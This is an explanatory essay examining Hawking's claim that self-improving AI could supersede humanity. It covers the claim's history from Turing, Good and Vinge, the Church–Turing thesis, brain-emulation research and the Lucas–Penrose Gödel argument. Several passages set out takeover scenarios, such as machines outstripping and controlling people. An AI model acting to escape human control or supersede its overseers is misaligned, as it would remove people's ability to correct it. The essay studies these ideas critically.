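# The technological singularity: claims about superintelligence and the arguments over whether a computer can match the human mind

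## What did Hawking claim, and who had claimed it before him?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which people can no longer control or predict technological growth. In most versions the cause is an intelligence explosion, in which people build a machine clever enough to design a better one, that machine designs one better still, and each generation arrives sooner than the last. Human-level AI can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, about as well as they do it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

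Perhaps the most widely reported statement of the idea came from the physicist Stephen Hawking. In an interview broadcast on 2 December 2014, the BBC asked him about the new system he used to speak, which Intel had developed with help from the British company Swiftkey. It used a basic form of AI that learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he replied that full AI could end the human race. It would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, while humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) also quoted the opening clause of his answer, "Once humans develop artificial intelligence". His claim was therefore conditional on humans developing AI, and he took it for granted that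 someone could build it.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A computer can do what a mind does.
2. People can build such a machine.
3. The machine would go on to build better ones, faster and faster.
4. The machines would leave people behind, even people who work with AI.

A critic has to refute only one of these premises. In the BBC interview, Hawking asserted premises 3 and 4 and assumed premises 1 and 2, which he argued for elsewhere with varying care.

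### Hawking's other statements

In May 2014 Hawking wrote an article for The Independent, *Stephen Hawking*, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They supported premise 1 by arguing that no law of physics stops particles from forming arrangements that compute better than the particles in a human brain. This is a good reply to anyone who believes that no matter could think better than the human brain. It is a weaker reply to anyone who denies that thinking is computation, because it already treats the brain as an arrangement of particles that computes.

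Hawking was more cautious about premise 3 in the article than in the interview. He and his co-authors wrote that an "explosive transition is possible", but seven months later he told the BBC that AI "would" take off. For premise 4, they gave imagined examples of a technology out-inventing human researchers and out-manipulating human leaders. They didn't argue separately that people can build such a technology, and remarked only that research was moving fast and that the coming decades would bring much more.

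Hawking stated premise 1 most plainly in October 2016, when he opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. According to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he saw "no deep difference" between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve. He concluded that computers can in theory emulate human intelligence and exceed it. If there is no deep difference, it follows that computers can emulate human intelligence, but showing that they can exceed it takes a further argument. The university's own article around the transcript gives one, which is that a machine doesn't have the limited memory and slow biochemistry of a brain.

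Hawking said nothing in the speech about machines redesigning themselves. He hoped that our minds would one day be "amplified by AI", and the 2014 article has a similar line about AI tools magnifying human intelligence. He never asked in these texts whether the amplified humans would still fall behind, though it is at least a fair question. He assumed throughout that working with AI would not save people from being overtaken, which is the second half of premise 4.

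The fullest version is *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, a chapter of Hawking's posthumous book *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018). All four premises appear there:

- For premise 1 he started from the earthworm. He thought its brain works in no significantly different way from a computer, and that evolution rules out a qualitative difference between a worm's brain and a human's. So a computer can in principle match a human.
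- For premise 2 he relied on Moore's law, which he stated as a doubling of computer speed and memory every eighteen months. If it holds, he expected machines to become more intelligent than people, probably within a century.
- For premise 3 he named a threshold. Once an AI is better than humans at designing AI, it can improve itself without human help, and the end product may exceed us by more than we exceed snails.
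- For premise 4 he repeated the words he had given the BBC.

Premise 2 has the weakest support. Moore's law is about hardware, and faster hardware would still need a program to make it intelligent. In the BBC's 2014 report, Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, had said that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". In his chapter, Hawking attributes almost the same phrase to unnamed "others" and replies that he is "not so sure", but he gives no further argument at that point.

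### The idea before Hawking

Almost none of this was new, as Hawking acknowledged by crediting Irving Good and Vernor Vinge. The fear is at least as old as the first electronic computers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing as saying in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

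The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Later writers credit the remark to von Neumann, though Ulam did not record which of the two men made it. Ulam did not mention intelligent machines in the passage.

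In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most writers date to 1965, the British mathematician Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. This argument contains Hawking's premises 3 and 4, but Good's tone was different. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to control it. He also thought someone would probably build one in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

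Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI research, was closer to Hawking in mood. The Conversation, in a reply to Hawking in December 2014, quoted his warning of 1967 that AI would arrive suddenly: researchers would have no experience with seriously intelligent machines, and a month or so later they would have a very intelligent one. Eighteen years later he turned the feedback into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting artificial researchers along with human ones, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Spending at a rate *R* adds artificial researchers:

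dc/dt = Rx

A larger community in turn makes computing cheaper at a faster rate:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Solomonoff chose *A* so that a community of the original size would double *x* every four years. Put together, the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

A quantity that grows in proportion to the square of its size reaches infinity at a definite date, whereas one that grows in proportion to its size grows exponentially and is finite at every date. If each year's spending would buy, at the starting prices, artificial researchers equal to a tenth of the human community (*R* = 0.1), the infinity comes after about eleven years. Those years would start around 2025, some forty years after Solomonoff wrote, when he expected the hardware for ten thousand human-equivalent machines to cost 100 million dollars. He wrote that an infinite result usually means the equations have stopped holding, and he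 thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing costs would keep falling. He still thought hundredfold growth within the eleven years was very likely.

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularized the idea of the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared how quickly natural selection and humans solve problems. Natural selection tests solutions in the world, one generation at a time. Humans can simulate outcomes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines that ran such simulations much faster still would surpass humans as humans surpassed other animals. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

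Two of Vinge's remarks bear on the premises. He listed several routes to superhuman intelligence, some of which involve people. A person linked closely enough to a computer, for example, might count as superhuman. He also granted that if the critics Roger Penrose and John Searle were right about machine minds, there might never be a singularity. Hardware would become very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up", and progress would level off. Vinge thus agreed with the later critics that much depends on premise 1, but he thought it was true.

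Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading made the prediction closest to Hawking's in his book *March of the Machines* (1997). His former colleague J. Mark Bishop recounts in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* that Warwick said robots already had the brain power of an insect, would soon have that of a cat and then a human, and would quickly outdo their makers after that.

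The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the dates that most people now remember. He told Science Friday that he had predicted as early as 1999 that a computer would be able to do anything a human can by 2029. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* put the singularity at around 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept that date. He bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier to design, so the price of computing falls exponentially. By his count, a dollar in 2024 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. But he expects people to merge with the machines, extending their brains with artificial neurons to keep up. Kurzweil accepts premises 1 to 3 and, for people who merge, rejects premise 4.

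### Three meanings of "singularity"

Hawking and the others who have made such claims use "singularity" in three senses. The first is steady acceleration, in which technology improves along an exponential curve that becomes steep. Kurzweil argues this way, and he insists that "singularity" is a metaphor, since exponential growth never reaches infinity. The second is a limit on prediction. For Vinge, the singularity is the point where "our models must be discarded", because nobody can foresee what minds greater than ours would do. The third is the intelligence explosion of Good and Solomonoff, which Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

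Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, concludes that all careful accounts include acceleration, a break in human history and superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, had argued in 2007 that the definitions conflict, and he seems right. Vinge said nobody could predict the world after the singularity, but people who use a curve to date the singularity and then describe what follows are claiming to do so. Acceleration can also go on for a long time without any machine redesigning itself. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, he described one long exponential with no decisive tipping point. He was using the steady-acceleration meaning, and a person could agree with him and still think Hawking was wrong.

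Hawking's claim was about an intelligence explosion among machines. Evidence that computing is getting cheaper, or that the future is hard to predict, does not establish that claim.

### Bishop's reply

Bishop, who works at Goldsmiths, University of London, answered Hawking in an essay of March 2015 and then in a longer chapter. He thinks Hawking is wrong about the singularity but right about the danger. He thinks the singularity depends on strong AI, the idea that a machine could think, understand and be conscious because it runs the right program. Weak AI aims only to simulate intelligent behaviour. Bishop rejects strong AI because he thinks computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight, and he calls what they lack the "humanity gap". If the gap is permanent, premise 1 is false. He also concludes, against premise 4, that a human mind working alongside an AI will always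 be more powerful than that AI on its own. He worries instead about armed robots that fire without a human decision, and about automated systems that provoke one another faster than anyone can step in. Neither danger depends on machines outgrowing us. His harmless example is a pair of pricing programs on Amazon that bid an out-of-print book about flies up to more than 23 million dollars. His other example is the armed sentry robots that South Korea installed on its border with the North.

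## Why would anyone think a computer can do all that a mind does?

Bishop disagrees with Hawking mainly over premise 1, that a computer can do what a mind does. People who accept the premise have argued for it in three ways. Some hold that thinking is itself computation. Others hold that a computer could simulate a brain closely enough to behave as the brain does. Hawking argued that evolution had turned something like a worm's brain into a human one without adding anything that a computer lacks. Judging any of these arguments first requires knowing what a computer can do in principle.

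### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a paper tape. The tape is a row of squares, each of them blank or holding one symbol, and the machine reads one square at a time. It has a finite number of internal states and a finite table of rules. For each state and symbol, the table fixes what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. A very small machine can add one to a binary number. It starts at the rightmost digit and has two rules:

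- If the square holds 1, write 0 and move one square to the left.
- If the square holds 0 or is blank, write 1 and stop.

If the tape starts with 1011, which is eleven, it will change to 1010, then 1000, then 1100, which is twelve.

A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any input, eventually stops with the right output on its tape. Adding one is a simple example. The halting function, which is 1 if a given Turing machine eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever, is not computable because no Turing machine can work out its value in every case. Turing also described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other Turing machine if its tape holds a description of that machine. An ordinary computer is roughly a universal machine with a limited tape.

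In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who did sums by rote, and the philosopher Jack Copeland explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) that Turing was idealizing the clerk's work. Logicians call a method "effective" if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives the result in finitely many steps, and can be followed with only paper and pencil and without insight or ingenuity. The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim in 1936.

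The evidence for the Church-Turing thesis is very good. Nobody has found an effective method that a Turing machine can't carry out, and several quite different definitions of an effective method pick out exactly the same functions. But the thesis is about what a human clerk can do by following rules, so it implies nothing about a machine or a brain that does something a clerk cannot.

Philosophers have often overstated what Turing proved. Copeland, in an earlier edition of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Church-Turing Thesis*, quotes Daniel Dennett as saying that Turing had proven that his universal machine can compute any function that any computer, of any design, can compute. Turing had proven this only for Turing machines. The mistake is easy to make. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini describes how astonished he was by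 the wording of his own entry on AI when it appeared in a 2006 encyclopedia.

It is logically possible for a machine to do more than an ordinary Turing machine. Suppose a Turing machine takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter of a second for its third, and so on, so that it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. To find out whether another Turing machine halts, it writes 0 on an answer square, simulates the other machine, and changes the 0 to 1 if that machine stops. After two seconds the square holds the right answer, which no ordinary Turing machine can supply in every case. Nobody knows how to build such a device, but its description contains no contradiction, so if real machines can't do more than Turing machines, the reason must lie in physics.

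### The physical Church–Turing thesis

The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis in 1985. In Copeland's formulation, a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The formulation allows for approximation because many physical quantities seem to vary continuously, while a Turing machine works in separate steps with finitely many symbols, so it can't copy a continuous system perfectly. The thesis is a claim about the laws of nature, and Copeland regards it as an open question.

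The logician Robin Gandy gave a partial argument for this view in 1980. He showed that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any deterministic machine that works in separate steps and meets three conditions: its parts can't be smaller than some minimum size, its signals can't travel faster than some maximum speed, and each change depends only on the immediate surroundings. He explicitly excluded continuous systems, and the voltage across a neuron's membrane is, as far as anyone can tell, continuous.

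In *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, Piccinini distinguishes a bold version of the physical thesis from a modest one. The bold version covers every physical process, while the modest version covers only those that a person could use to compute, by choosing the input, reading the output, repeating the run, and stating in advance the rule that connects input to output. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, there are good reasons to believe the modest version, because every computing device that people have built or are building computes only functions that a Turing machine can compute.

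The modest thesis supports premise 1 more than it may seem to, because a person who could reliably answer some class of written questions that no Turing machine can answer would be a counterexample to the thesis. Penrose believes that mathematicians do something like this. But much intellectual work has no rule that fixes the right answer in advance, so the modest thesis doesn't cover all of premise 1. It also guarantees only that a suitable program exists, not that anyone will find it.

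Writers on the singularity tend to assume the bold version of the thesis, that a Turing machine can calculate everything in nature, including the human mind. The computer scientist Hutter (2012) assumes this "without further argument" in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, though he adds that his conclusions seldom depend on it. Wolpert (2024) uses the thesis to connect computer science to physics in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*.

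The idea that a computer can do all that a mind does is a reasonable working assumption, but it is unproven. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives some reason not to abandon it too quickly. When physicists simulate certain particles on a grid, spurious extra particles appear, a problem called fermion doubling. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, Aaronson warns against calling a piece of physics non-computable just because the first method of simulating it failed.

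### Is thinking a kind of computation?

If computationalism is true, the right program would have a mind, and premise 1 follows almost immediately. Hilary Putnam developed an influential early form of the view, known as functionalism, in the 1960s. He proposed that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. On his view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury, interacts with beliefs and desires, and leads to wincing and avoidance. He compared mental states to the states in a Turing machine's table, which are also defined by what they do. Just as the adding machine above could be made of brass or silicon, an octopus and a person might both be in pain despite their very different nervous systems.

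In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor argued that thoughts are built like sentences, out of symbols in the brain, and that thinking consists of operations on those symbols. The operations depend only on the symbols' form, much as a child can do long division by following the rules without knowing why they work. This explains how a purely physical thing could reason, because logicians had already found rules that depend only on the form of sentences and never lead from true sentences to false ones.

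Putnam later turned against the view. He argued that every physical system carries out every computation of a simple kind, so it is uninformative to say that the brain computes. For example, the molecules in a wall pass through four different arrangements in four seconds. If we label those arrangements 1011, 1010, 1000 and 1100, in that order, the wall has carried out the sum above, adding one to eleven.

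Copeland has a good reply to this, which is that somebody who already knew the answer chose the labels afterwards, so the answer came entirely from the labelling. Chalmers and Copeland also point out that a real adding machine would have given the right result for other numbers, while nothing about the wall ensures that it would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such replies led philosophers to require that a computation match the causes at work in the system that performs it. With that restriction, "the brain computes" is a substantial claim that could be false.

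A critic writing in The New Atlantis restates the basic premise of AI as the claim that the mind is an instance of some Turing machine. He asks which Turing machine it is, and which physical properties of the brain a complete simulation could leave out. Nobody can yet answer either question. That doesn't refute computationalism, but it leaves the view a research programme with a good deal still to prove.

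### Could a computer simulate a brain?

The second route doesn't require that the brain is a computer. A weather model isn't made of weather, and the atmosphere needn't be computing anything for the model to work. The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the argument in three steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines emulation as simulation of a system's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He then argues:

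1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

By "machine" he means a complex system whose parts follow laws, which every other organ of the body also seems to be. "Before long" means within centuries, and "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He allows that a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban could prevent AI from being built.

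The second step rests on the claim that computers can simulate the physics of very small things to any desired accuracy, which amounts to the bold physical thesis. In 1981, the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed how this claim could fail. A wave obeying the standard three-dimensional wave equation can start from a computable state and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can approximate. No one yet knows whether a real wave could start in such a state. Penrose thinks the brain relies on non-computable quantum processes, which would make the claim fail in a broadly similar way.

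Chalmers replies that a singularity doesn't require the AI to be a computer. If brains use some exotic process, engineers could build devices that use it too. This reply defends the possibility of a singularity but not premise 1, at least as Hawking put it. Bishop objects to the claim that *computation* is enough, and anyone who appeals to exotic hardware has conceded that point to him.

Chaos is less of an obstacle to emulating a mind than it seems, because an emulation doesn't need to predict what a particular brain will do. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every tenth of a second, an error of one part in a billion will swamp the calculation in about three seconds. No instrument could measure a living brain finely enough to predict what the person will say next week. But a climate model can produce realistic weather even though it can't forecast the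 weather on a given day fifty years from now. Two perfect physical copies of one brain would also come to behave differently, because random jostling of molecules would affect them differently, yet either copy would be as intelligent as the original.

Much the same goes for randomness. If atoms decay at random, with probability one no Turing machine can reproduce an endless record of their decays, but a program can still draw on a random or pseudo-random source and show the same typical behavior. Infinite precision is a more serious worry, since almost all real numbers are uncomputable. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no evidence that a physical system can use the exact value of a real number, and a warm, noisy brain seems unlikely to be an exception.

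John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a perfect emulation of a brain might still not have a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he sets the dispute aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. This is fair if the question is whether a machine could do all the intellectual work that people do, but it doesn't establish strong AI, the claim Bishop attacks.

Finally, some people deny that the brain is a machine, usually because they think a non-physical mind acts on it. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence that anything non-physical influences behaviour in a way nobody could emulate. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

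### Hawking's worm

Hawking argues in two steps, from computers to worms and then from worms to people. The second step is weaker than it sounds, because small evolutionary changes can add up to a difference in kind. Birds descend from animals that could not fly, though no single generation took to the air. Hawking gives a possible example himself in his chapter *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, where he writes that at some point information processing became so intelligent that "life forms became conscious". If a worm is not conscious and a person is, most people would call that a qualitative difference. Hawking could answer that consciousness comes from more of the same processing. He may be right, but he would need an argument about consciousness to show it, because the fact that people evolved from simpler animals is not enough.

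Evolution does make it implausible that humans have a special ingredient that all other animals lack. Hawking's argument therefore has force against someone who believes in such an ingredient, but not against someone who thinks that even a worm's brain does more than compute, because Hawking asserts without argument that it doesn't.

Chalmers has a better argument, which doesn't depend on comparing worms with computers. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. A critic could reply that evolution was enormously lucky, or that it needed a history too complex for anyone to repeat. And what people build might not be a computer, so this argument doesn't establish premise 1 either.

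### Three senses of "can"

All these arguments are about what computers can do in principle, which is a very weak sense of "can". One effective method for deciding whether a formula of elementary logic is always true is to try every combination of true and false for its variables. With 300 variables there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will ever solve the problem this way even though it is computable.

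For this reason computer scientists have a separate thesis about time, the extended Church–Turing thesis. Under this thesis, if some device can compute a function in *T* steps, a Turing machine can compute it in at most *T*ᵏ steps, where *k* is a fixed number that depends on the problem. A Turing machine may then be much slower than the device, but not exponentially slower. Copeland notes that this is an empirical claim too, and that quantum computers may refute it.

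Hutter cites estimates of between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations per second for the brain. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ in 2022, so by these estimates speed is no obstacle. But the estimates come from counting neurons and synapses, extrapolating from simulations of tiny parts of the brain, and comparing speech recognition programs with the auditory cortex. If thinking depends on the chemistry inside each neuron, an emulation would need far more operations per second.

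The third sense is whether engineers know how to make a computer do something. They may not, even if the computer could do it in a reasonable time. There is now some evidence about this for brain emulation.

### How far has brain emulation come?

According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025), a brain emulation aims to match a brain's components and the causal processes inside it, at some chosen level of detail. This is stricter than Chalmers' definition, which is about behaviour. To build one, researchers must record the brain's activity, map its wiring and turn both into a working model.

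Mapping has gone furthest in the fruit fly. In 2024 researchers published the connectome, or wiring map, of an adult fly's brain. They cut the brain into thousands of very thin slices, photographed each slice with an electron microscope and traced the wiring from one slice to the next. The map contains 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, according to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026). Also in 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation.

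In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a simulation of a fruit fly's brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the model covers more than 125,000 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds the program turns events in the virtual world, such as contact with food or dust on the antennae, into currents in the matching sensory neurons. The activity spreads through the network to a few output neurons that steer the body, set its speed and extend its mouthparts.

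The virtual fly walks, grooms and feeds. Eon claims that it reproduces behaviour with 91 percent accuracy, according to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, which also describes the model's limits. The original scan covered only the brain, so the team could not trace the motor neurons that drive the body. Instead, the team linked brain signals to ready-made movement patterns. The simulated connections never change, so the fly can't form long-term memories. For vision, Eon added a separate model that predicts how the fly's visual neurons would respond.

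Lifelike movement is poor evidence that an emulation has captured how a brain works. In August 2026, Tuthill and colleagues reported in *The digital sphinx* that they had connected a roundworm's neural wiring to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network, by trial and error, to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, even though its wiring came from a worm. Eon's model differs because it uses a real fly's wiring, but its behaviour alone is still poor evidence that it works as a fly's brain does.

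A newer map fills one gap in Eon's data. It covers the whole central nervous system of a male fly, including the nerve cord, which contains the leg motor neurons. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) puts the total at about 166,700 neurons. Within weeks, people had posted videos of the fly's brain playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber demonstration's creator admitted that it worked on only one piece of music.

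Mammals are much further off. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses, and recordings from some 75,000 of its neurons. A whole mouse brain has 70 million neurons. In 2023, as Maximilian Schons recounts in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping one would take up to 17 years. The imaging would cost 200 to 300 million dollars, and paying people to correct the tracing would cost another 7 to 21 billion. Schons, who led the 2025 report, now thinks that five years and 100 million dollars could be enough, thanks to three advances:

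- Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can do the work of electron microscopes.
- They can make each neuron glow in its own colour.
- AI can do much of the correcting.

Eon told The Decoder's readers to expect a mouse emulation within two years. Even by Schons' estimate, the map alone would take longer.

A map of a brain isn't enough to emulate it. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* names experimental data as the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms, and notes that nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain neuron by neuron. It estimates that researchers could perhaps build faithful models of brains with under a million neurons within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a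 human brain simulation* describes human emulation as a matter of "when, not if", but probably a few decades away.

In a guide to the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025), Schons reports sceptics' complaint that there is still no convincing digital version of the roundworm, which has only 302 neurons. The sceptics also cite the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain and missed several of its original goals. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects a digital human soon, and a problem for Hawking, who thought a worm's brain was the easy case. It is weak evidence against premise 1, because researchers mostly lack measurements, and nobody has found a process in a neuron that a computer can't simulate.

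Human-level AI does not have to wait for emulation either. The State of Brain Emulation Report's *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) stresses that today's AI systems are designed in fundamentally different ways from brains. If one of them came to do all the intellectual work that people do, premise 1 would be true of behaviour, whether or not anyone had emulated even a worm's brain.

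## Does Gödel's theorem show that mathematicians can outdo any computer?

Some critics think Gödel's theorem refutes premise 1. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mechanical rules for arithmetic leaves some questions about whole numbers unsettled. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas, and later the Oxford mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, argued that people can see answers the rules don't give, so the human mind can't be a computer. If they are right, no program can do every piece of intellectual work that people can, however fast the machine. Bishop relies on Penrose when he claims that computers lack mathematical insight.

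### The incompleteness theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules of proof. A program can apply the rules in every possible order and print the resulting theorems, so a formal system amounts to a program that lists sentences. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. Some useful systems are both consistent and complete. Koellner (2018) points out in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that Euclidean geometry, for example, has a complete set of axioms.

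Peano arithmetic, the standard system for arithmetic, has axioms about zero, counting, addition and multiplication, along with the principle of mathematical induction. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, there is a sentence about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor refute. Adding axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem holds for every consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms can be listed by a program. Gödel's second theorem shows that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

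Gödel gave every formula and every proof in a formal system a number, so that some sentences about numbers could also be read as sentences about proofs. He then constructed a sentence, which logicians call the system's Gödel sentence, that means roughly "this sentence is unprovable in the system". If the system proved it, the sentence would be false, and a contradiction would follow. So a consistent system can't prove the sentence, which means the sentence is true.

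### A program that examines itself

Penrose often uses an easier version of the argument, about whether a program will ever halt. A program that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will never halt, and anyone can see why. A program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes may or may not halt, and nobody has proved which.

Suppose someone writes a program *A* to certify runs that never stop. We number all the programs that take one whole number as input: *C*₀, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. Given two numbers *p* and *n*, *A* examines what program *C*ₚ does with the input *n*. If *A* establishes that this run will go on forever, *A* itself stops, and that is the certificate. Otherwise *A* keeps going. *A* is sound if it never issues a false certificate:

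If *A*(*p*, *n*) stops, then *C*ₚ(*n*) never stops.

Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, takes sixteen steps over the rest of the argument, but five are enough:

1. Give *A* the same number twice, so that it examines what program *n* does when its input is its own number. If *A*(*n*, *n*) stops, then *C*ₙ(*n*) never stops.
2. *A*(*n*, *n*) depends on only one number, so it is one of the programs on the list. Call it *C*ₖ. For every *n*, *A*(*n*, *n*) and *C*ₖ(*n*) are the same computation.
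3. Now let *n* be *k*. *A*(*k*, *k*) and *C*ₖ(*k*) are the same computation.
4. By step 1, if *A*(*k*, *k*) stops, then *C*ₖ(*k*) never stops. Since they are the same computation, if it stops, it never stops.
5. So it never stops.

We have worked out that *C*ₖ(*k*) runs forever, but *A* can't certify this, because it would have to stop to do so. Penrose supposes that *A* contains every method mathematicians have for showing that a program runs forever. Then we know something that all our methods together can't establish, which is absurd. He concludes that no sound program contains all our methods, or at least none that we could know to be sound.

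### Lucas's game

Lucas made the first well-known argument of this kind in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), where he described it as a game. His opponent first presents a definite machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then finds the Gödel sentence of the corresponding formal system. The machine can't produce that sentence as true, but Lucas can see that it is. The opponent may add the sentence as a new axiom, but the improved machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. A routine that kept adding Gödel sentences forever wouldn't help either, because a finite rule would have to generate them, and the enlarged system would still be incomplete. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if Lucas's argument succeeds, the computational theory of mind is false.

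Lucas could have used Turing's result about halting instead of Gödel's theorem. In his retrospect, *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), he admits that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies directly to machines, but says that Gödel's gave him "something more".

Turing had already replied to this sort of argument in 1950. He granted that any given machine will fail on some question, but pointed out that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who beats one machine hasn't beaten all machines at once. Lucas answered that he didn't need to beat them all, because if a mind is a machine, it is some particular machine, and one thing the mind can do that the machine can't is enough to show that they are different. He conceded that the question might be "rather niggling, even trivial".

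This is a good reply if the question is whether the mind is a machine, but much of Hawking's claim could still be true even if the reply is right. A machine that matched people at everything except recognizing its own Gödel sentence could still do physics, write software and design its successor.

Lucas also allowed that a very complicated system of valves and relays might one day acquire a mind of its own. It would then no longer count as a machine in his sense, because nobody could work out from its parts even the limits of what it would do. But if the system is a digital computer running a program, Gödel's theorem still applies, however complicated the program becomes. So Lucas would have to either deny that such a computer could do everything a mind does or give up his argument.

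### Do we really know that the Gödel sentence is true?

The best-known objection goes back to Putnam, who made it in 1960 against a similar argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Gödel showed only that if a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. People can prove this conditional, but so can the system itself. The system can't prove that it is consistent, and a person handed a long and unfamiliar list of rules may not know whether they are consistent either.

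The halting version has the same gap. If *A* is unsound, *A*(*k*, *k*) might stop because it wrongly certified that *C*ₖ(*k*) never stops. The five steps establish only that, if *A* is sound, *C*ₖ(*k*) never stops.

Chalmers (1995), reviewing Penrose in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, asks what we should expect if some sound formal system *F* captured our powers of reasoning. We should expect to be able to prove that *F*'s Gödel sentence is true if *F* is consistent, but not that *F* is consistent. Since *F* might be as complicated as a human brain, it would be no surprise if we couldn't tell whether it is consistent. So we could fail in the same way that Lucas predicts the machine will.

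Putnam had suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system proves every sentence, while people are selective about what they assert. When they find a contradiction, they withdraw one of the conflicting claims. He thought a mind could reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, since Gödel ruled out only a formal proof inside the system.

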